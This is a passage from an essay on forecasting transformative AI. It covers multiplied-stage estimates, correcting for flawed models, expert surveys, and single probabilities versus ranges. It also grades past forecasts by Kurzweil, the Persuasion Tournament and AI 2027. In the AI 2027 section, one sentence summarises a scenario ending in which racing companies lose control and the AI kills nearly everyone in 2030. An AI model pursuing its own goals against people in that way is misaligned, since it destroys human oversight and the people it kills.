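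Low odds can be right, since a plan with ten real obstacles usually fails. But multiplying the chances of each step can give too low an answer if the steps share causes. Suppose there are five steps, and AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Each step considered alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.3^5, which is about 30%. Each success makes it more likely that AI is easy, so the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, should rise from 60% for the first to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89% for the others. People find it hard to revise their estimates that far for a success they are only imagining.

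A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of an event's stages can get too low a figure by not raising the later probabilities to reflect success at the earlier stages. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but a candidate who has survived three stages that were expected to eliminate him has better than even odds at the fourth.

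Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the objection and say they conditioned on the earlier steps. They assume, for example, that a world on the way to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's does. They also argue that success raises some risks, because a country that sees a rival invent AGI might go to war over it. This second argument is a good one, and it shows that dependence between steps does not always make the event more likely.

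Two of their ten judgements still depend on one doubtful estimate, that a brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second. This is at least a hundred thousand times Carlsmith's figure. The estimate determines how cheap computing has to become in the third step and how many chips the world would need in the fifth. If Carlsmith's figure were right and both steps became certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 5.4%.

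Critics also ask whether the list leaves out other routes. The steps allow for any algorithm, but their order matters because, once the first two have succeeded, researchers have machines that can think and that learn faster than people. Whether those machines would then help to cut costs, design robots and plan factories is the same question as whether Good's feedback loop would occur. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI would speed up hardware much, because chips are close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. Someone who disagrees with them about this will disagree about three or four steps at once.

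The target also excludes outcomes that many people would count as the transition. A system that did all of AI research but could not fold laundry would fail at the fourth step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and expect "stunning advancements" before 2043, so their 0.4% estimate does not imply that little will change.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Every estimate so far depends on sound reasoning. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), where their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the risk was extremely small. But the chance of a mistake in a scientific argument is much larger than the probabilities such arguments produce, so most of the remaining risk may come from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

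If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability that the argument produces, P(A) is the reader's confidence in the argument, and P(X|not A) is the probability the reader would give X without it. For P(X|not A), a reader of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could use the estimates of the contest's judges, which ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043.

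| Confidence in the ten-step argument | Result if the fallback is 10% | Result if the fallback is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 23% |

To keep the result below 1%, a reader who would otherwise say 10% has to be about 94% sure that the argument is sound, which is a lot of confidence to place in ten guesses about the next two decades.

The correction can lower a model's estimate as well as raise it. Roodman's model, fitted to world output, gives an even chance of explosive growth by 2047. Someone who gives the model a 20% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the probability at 10%, should say 18%. The correction is larger when the model's original figure is more extreme.

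A weakness of the formula is that it requires a value for P(X|not A) but doesn't provide a way to estimate it. The judges had presumably met arguments like these before, so their estimates may already allow for them. A faulty argument can also reach a roughly correct conclusion, for example when two mistakes cancel out. The formula is more useful for showing that a very small probability needs very strong support than for finding the probability that should replace it.

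### Asking experts

Instead of building a model, a forecaster can ask people who work on AI. The practice goes back to 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people at a series of lectures in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), most respondents expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least fifty years.

AI Impacts has run the best-known recent series, led by Katja Grace. It puts two questions about the same achievement. One asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when they will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. These are the median dates for a 50% chance:

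| Year of the survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents in 2016 may have given a later date for the full automation of occupations than for tasks because the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons will find full automation harder to imagine than someone who has thought about "tasks". Sarma and colleagues suggest instead that full automation of occupations also requires the economy to adopt the machines. That seems less likely, because respondents were told to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore adoption, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard the two questions as logically equivalent.

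Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every task moved thirteen years closer. This change drew the most attention, and commentators took it as a sign that experts had revised their views after ChatGPT appeared. They probably had, since the date for occupations also moved closer. But the gap between the two dates, whatever its cause, is five times as large as that change, so the surveys are better evidence of the direction in which opinion is moving than of any particular year. Many respondents were probably working out an answer on the spot, since a person with a settled belief about when machines will overtake people would not move it by seven decades because of one word in the question.

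Small changes in the target also have large effects on forecasts. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 164 people at AI conferences when machines would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for, avoiding the term AGI. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at two general AI conferences.

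The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

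Readers can easily miss that the 2050 date assumes AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of it falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. This is approximate because medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. Without the condition, the experts' date for an even chance would be later than 2050. That is hard to reconcile with Alexander's view that the 2050s are no longer plausible, though the strict definition may partly explain the difference. On Metaculus, where the criteria are easier to meet, the crowd's estimate in early 2026 was about 2033.

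A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. In an earlier round, the institute asked its experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, though they follow the same field and read the same papers. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the technology but have no forecasting record, while superforecasters have one but may not know the technology, and nobody has evidence about how to weigh the two groups' forecasts against each other.

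### Scenarios and signs to watch for

Vinge recommended comparing events with several scenarios. In his 1993 essay he had named symptoms of an approaching Singularity, such as unemployment caused by technology, and he had also described a future in which it never came. If the signs of one scenario kept appearing and those of the other did not, people would know which they were in.

Military planners have long prepared for invasions without first agreeing on how probable they are, and Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AGI. The planners pick situations that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle unprepared. The RAND review, most of which language models drafted under human direction, describes three groups of forecasters whose views could serve as the basis for scenarios. The first expects larger versions of present systems to reach AGI by the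 early 2030s. The second thinks researchers still need new ideas, which could take until the 2050s or longer. The third, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects the economy to change slowly even if AGI arrives early.

Planners can then ask which measures would be useful in each scenario. Staff who can test AI systems would be useful in all three. A law designed for AGI arriving within five years would be useful only in the first, so planners should decide beforehand what evidence would lead them to pass it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

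A trigger works only if someone can tell when it has been met. METR's current tasks are too short to measure the first trigger, which concerns work that takes weeks. The companies hold the best data on the second and may not want to share them.

Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* also encourage the overconfidence that Hanson saw in inside views, because every detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Using scenarios still requires estimating probabilities. A ministry can prepare for only so many things, and when it calls one scenario plausible and leaves out another, it is roughly judging how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues concede that without such judgements, a sufficiently terrible scenario could justify almost any expense.

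### One number or a range

Even if forecasters cannot avoid probabilities, a single number may not make sense. Most people would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin that someone has tossed ten thousand times and found to be fair and for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, but they know far more about the first coin. Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a belief about the second coin is better represented by a set of probabilities, perhaps everything from 20% to 80%, an approach called imprecise probability. On this view, a forecaster who gives AGI by 2036 an 8% chance is claiming knowledge that nobody has, and a range of 1% to 18% would represent the evidence more accurately.

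Defenders of single numbers answer that the coins differ in how their probabilities change with evidence. After one tail, the probability of heads stays at 50% for the fair coin. For the coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule also starts at 50% but drops to 33% after one tail. A forecaster who uses the rule has one number at any time and still expresses ignorance by how readily they revise it. Davidson's model works the same way, and he describes its outputs as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

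The philosopher Adam Elga argued for single numbers in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). His argument can be applied to the mathematics problems with two bets. The first loses $10 if AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if AI solves one by then and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose someone adopts the whole range between the two quarters of the panel, from 30% to 81%. The first bet is a bad one at 81%, and the second is a bad one at 30%. The person may therefore refuse each bet when it is offered and miss a certain gain. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one of them. Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person would look ahead and take both bets, but they then need a rule for making decisions in sequence, and they do not agree on one.

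Ranges have a practical advantage where mistakes are costly. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs $1 billion and would prevent $12 billion of damage if AGI came by 2036. At the central estimate of 8%, the expected benefit is $0.96 billion, so a government that uses only that estimate will narrowly decide against preparing. A government that uses the range can compare the worst errors. If 18% is right and it does nothing, it gives up an expected net benefit of $1.16 billion. If 1% is right and it prepares, it wastes an expected $0.88 billion. The first error is larger, so a government that wants to limit its largest regret will prepare.

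The decision now depends on the ends of the range, which are no more certain than the central estimate. Davidson got his 1% and 18% by choosing inputs he found plausible, just as he got his 8%. If the upper end were 15%, the largest regret from doing nothing would be $0.8 billion, which would reverse the decision. A range represents his uncertainty better than a single number only if readers treat its ends as rough too.

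Single probabilities are better than ranges for scoring forecasters. If a forecaster says 8% on many questions, readers can check whether about 8% of the events happen, whereas "between 1% and 18%" is consistent with very different records. A forecast of a single event that happens once or never can't be checked this way, but readers can check its inputs now. Davidson published a tool that lets people enter their own inputs, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own estimates for the ten steps in their forecast. Someone who gets 5% where they got 0.4% can then see whether the disagreement is about wars, robots or the speed of a brain.

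## How the forecasts have done

Nobody can grade a forecast of the transition itself until it happens or the predicted date passes. But many of the same forecasters made smaller predictions, such as what computers would do by 2009 or how well AI would score on a mathematics test, and the dates for those have passed. The grades depend heavily on the grader and on how they treat a prediction that comes true late.

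### Good, Vinge and the receding date

Good's forecast failed, since nobody built an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He claimed only that the event was more likely than not, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement. It is not evidence against his argument that machines could design better machines, because that argument did not include a date.

Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 is still unresolved. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. A forecast of AI "within thirty years" is never proved wrong if each new enthusiast counts the thirty years from a later date.

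Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala found a similar pattern in 95 dated predictions. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished dated predictions from other kinds, such as plans, in which AI arrives only if someone takes a particular approach. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, examines five cases. They include Kurzweil's predictions, which a grader can check against the calendar, and Omohundro's argument about the drives of advanced AI, which has no deadline.

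If people keep predicting that AI is about twenty years away, that is a reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show that AI will never come. If it does come, those who made the prediction twenty years earlier will have been right. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil don't fit the pattern especially well, since Good allowed about 35 years, Vinge up to 37, and Kurzweil 30 for his 1999 Turing test prediction.

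Vinge listed unemployment caused by technology among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity. Automation has since reached skilled work such as programming. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that an AI company will one day rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers, but it does not think that day has come. If even AI companies still need their human programmers, the unemployment Vinge described has not reached the workers most exposed to it.

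He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace quickly. By 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *The AI 2027 Report* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* predicted that the public would come to see AI as a more important issue, but the survey it specified as a measure has shown no increase.

These symptoms are weak evidence because people who reject the Singularity expect some of them too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to take over many tasks. Vinge said an early end to progress in hardware would be a sign that the Singularity would not happen. That sign is more informative, and it has not appeared. This removes one way he could have been wrong, but hardware could keep improving without producing a superhuman mind.

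### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil has made far more predictions than Good or Vinge, and several people have graded them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Armstrong was not satisfied with the ratings he found online, so he recruited volunteers to make new ones. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) describes how they rated 172 predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people graded for him directly, and another group graded through Youtopia, a volunteering website. He later repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reproduces the results.

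| Graders | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only a small part of the difference. He calls a prediction essentially correct if it is likely to come true within a year or two, because his book grouped its predictions by decade. Counting the 12 predictions in this category as wrong would lower his score only from 86% to 78%.

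Much more depends on how a grader reads the words. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marks this correct, and his evidence includes jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets and music players that people clip to their sleeves. A grader who thinks a computer in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket would mark it false. Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he counted each core of a processor as a separate computer. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that nobody else uses "computer" that way.

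The graders also divided the book differently. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives the prediction one point out of two even though its only surprising part was wrong.

Unlike Armstrong's volunteers, Kurzweil had a stake in how his forecasts were judged. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that several enterprises depended on the credibility of his vision, including the Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. But some of the volunteers may not have known which products existed in 2009. Kurzweil complains that critics called his prediction of a translating telephone a failure when phone applications that translated speech had appeared by the end of that year.

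When a quantity grows exponentially, the same forecasting error can sound small when measured in years and large when measured as a ratio. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He later said he was a few years early, because IBM expected to start up a machine of that speed in 2012. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", and the fastest computer of 2010 was only about an eighth as fast as Kurzweil had predicted. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall is equivalent to a three-year delay.

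Whether a three-year error matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. Kurzweil began studying trends because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing, and an inventor who is three years early may go bankrupt. But three years are trivial in an argument with someone who expects human-level AI to take several centuries.

According to Vinge, most participants at a 1992 workshop expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain is right, at least one computer was already faster by 2010, so the forecast came true early in its range.

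Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. Armstrong's graders were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality, including the claim that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The statement they rated most accurate on average was that a human underclass would still exist.

One reader of Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. He wrongly predicted that chips would use carbon nanotubes, but correctly predicted that large neural networks would be in wide use, which many experts would have dismissed in 1999. His success with software gives some support to his assumption that software would be ready in time, which was the weakest part of his 2029 argument.

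No single correction to Kurzweil's dates fits his record, because neural networks arrived on time and convincing artificial touch did not arrive at all. Some of Armstrong's readers wondered whether Kurzweil predicts the right events but expects them to happen twice as fast as they do. If so, his 1999 predictions for 2019 would come true in 2039, and a machine would pass the Turing test in 2059 instead of 2029.

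Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He argued that getting even 30% right was much better than chance because the predictions were specific. But nobody has worked out what chance would be, or asked other people in 1999 to grade the same list in advance. The volunteers' scores are good evidence that Kurzweil is overconfident, but without such a comparison they reveal little about how he ranks among forecasters.

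Kurzweil's best-known prediction will be judged by stricter rules. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they negotiated detailed rules for the test. The $20,000 they put up will go, with interest, to a foundation of the winner's choice. A chatbot that fools people in some other experiment doesn't settle the bet, which is still open.

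In a film Kurzweil made, a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet but says his own vision would be "essentially correct", because his critics expected the event centuries later or never. That is fair as a comparison of the two men's views of AI, but it would be a poor rule for grading dates in general, because a forecaster could keep extending the deadline as long as somebody else was more pessimistic.

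### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided many of these disputes because participants gave probabilities for precisely worded questions. In 2022, its 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by its publication.

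Four of them concerned AI tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

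| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result favours the experts' view by nearly four to one. The four outcomes together would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are not. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong about all four tests, so the table shows something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

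The experts' advantage may also have come from optimism about technology rather than better knowledge of AI. On climate technology, where progress was slow, the superforecasters came closer. In 2024 hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

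Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a great deal. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat the trend forecast. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly.

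Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI. In 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert on its standing panel was substantially underestimating progress.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* forecast faster progress than has occurred in most respects. In this scenario from April 2025, AI almost fully automates programming at a fictional American company in early 2027, then speeds up its own research and reaches superintelligence in about a year. In one of the two endings, companies and governments keep racing, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people keep control.

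Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained how the team developed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later. Romeo Dean prepared the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team drew on trends, war games and expert comments.

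Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median forecast of 2027 when the work began. His median had moved later by publication, but resetting the story in 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years. The scenario was therefore somewhat faster than his median when it was published. The team wrote most of its numerical timing forecasts late in the project to explain the reasoning behind the story, so these forecasts are not independent support for it.

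Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely course for the important developments and then had to invent details. For the machines' final goals, they picked an outcome they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because every specific alternative was also unlikely. A grader should therefore not expect every detail to come true, but the writers could also decide afterwards which details were important.

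Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions it lists include American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy, both of which came earlier than he had predicted. But Astral Codex Ten is Alexander's blog, so this assessment comes from a colleague introducing their joint project.

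In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures each result as a pace. If something took twice as long as the scenario predicted, its pace is 50%.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
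| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average of the fifteen gives 75% and the median is 84%, so the choice of method changes the result by up to nineteen percentage points.

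An error in a graph makes an even larger difference. The time horizon at which AI succeeds on 80% of programming tasks grew at 66% of the pace shown in the originally published curve, which contained the error. Compared with a central version of the model that leads to the same 2027 date, the pace was 104%. The same measurements can therefore put the scenario well behind schedule or slightly ahead, depending on which curve is used.

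In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The two grades are not comparable, because the second leaves out older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Progress may also have sped up, but the change in grade does not show by how much. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace an AI company's programmers in about mid-2027.

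The August review also covers predictions about politics and security. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, and the writers think they would have heard if this had happened. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but the writers doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard. Its prediction of a six-month gap between the best public Chinese and American models was more accurate, as the actual gap was about seven months.

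The most important prediction for Good's argument is how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. In February the writers lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped at the beginning of 2025. They concluded that AI was helping only about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally assumed it was at the start of the story. The feedback loop was therefore behind schedule, although revenue was ahead.

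### Ahead of events and behind them

The superforecasters of 2022 expected slower progress than occurred, and *AI 2027* expected faster progress, partly because they predicted different things. A test has fixed questions and an answer key, so developers can work toward a high score and check whether they have reached it. Jobs include work that no test covers, and new products need customers. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would pass tests and overestimated how soon machines would replace people or change daily life.

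*2025 in AI predictions* lists several forecasts that greatly overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the review calls mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and none did. Victor Taelin was ready to bet up to $100,000 that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of the year, but his prediction was wrong.

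Cotra's biological anchors report erred in the other direction on one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's explanation that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives nearly a fourfold improvement and the second gives 243-fold. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of an easy image-recognition task, for which researchers had already found most of the large gains.

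The division between tests and the wider world has exceptions. *AI 2027* overestimated a test score and slightly underestimated revenue. Forecasters in a separate survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 to be 88%, but it was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. Some forecasters had apparently overcorrected slightly for the surprises of earlier years.

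The same distinction helps explain how a forecaster can move the date of AGI later while AI keeps passing tests. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. But someone can expect the same scores as everyone else and still give a late date if they think the tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful.

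Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved from as early as 2026 to about 2033, even though AI won Olympiad gold in the meantime. Some of this apparent change may come from comparing different questions, since Metaculus has more than one about AGI, with different criteria. The *AI 2027* team also moved its dates later during 2025, then moved them back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that shift this much in one quarter are a poor basis for a plan that depends on a particular year.

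### From test scores to the transition

In the Persuasion Tournament, participants who did well on the 38 resolved questions gave about the same range of answers about the risks of the coming century as those who did badly. If the accurate forecasters had agreed about the distant future, their short-term record could have helped people decide whom to trust.

The two simple rules suggest why the link might be missing. A forecaster who always predicts no change would have done well in the tournament but would be certain to miss the transition, and one who always extends the trend would miss any break in it. People mostly do well on short-term questions by expecting the world to go on as before, which works in nearly every year but would not help in the year Vinge was writing about.

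Grading can improve forecasts of the steps leading to an unprecedented event. The AI Futures Project, for example, adjusted its schedule because events ran slower than it had forecast. But in August 2026 the project decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer as statements about technology but harder to grade, because if a government slows AI down and the forecast date passes, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong.

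No question about the transition itself has been resolved yet. The tournament's next results are due in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The bet with Kapor will be over by then, and the period Vinge predicted will be about to end. A machine could pass the Turing test and satisfy Bostrom without designing a better machine, so those two results would not test Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion.
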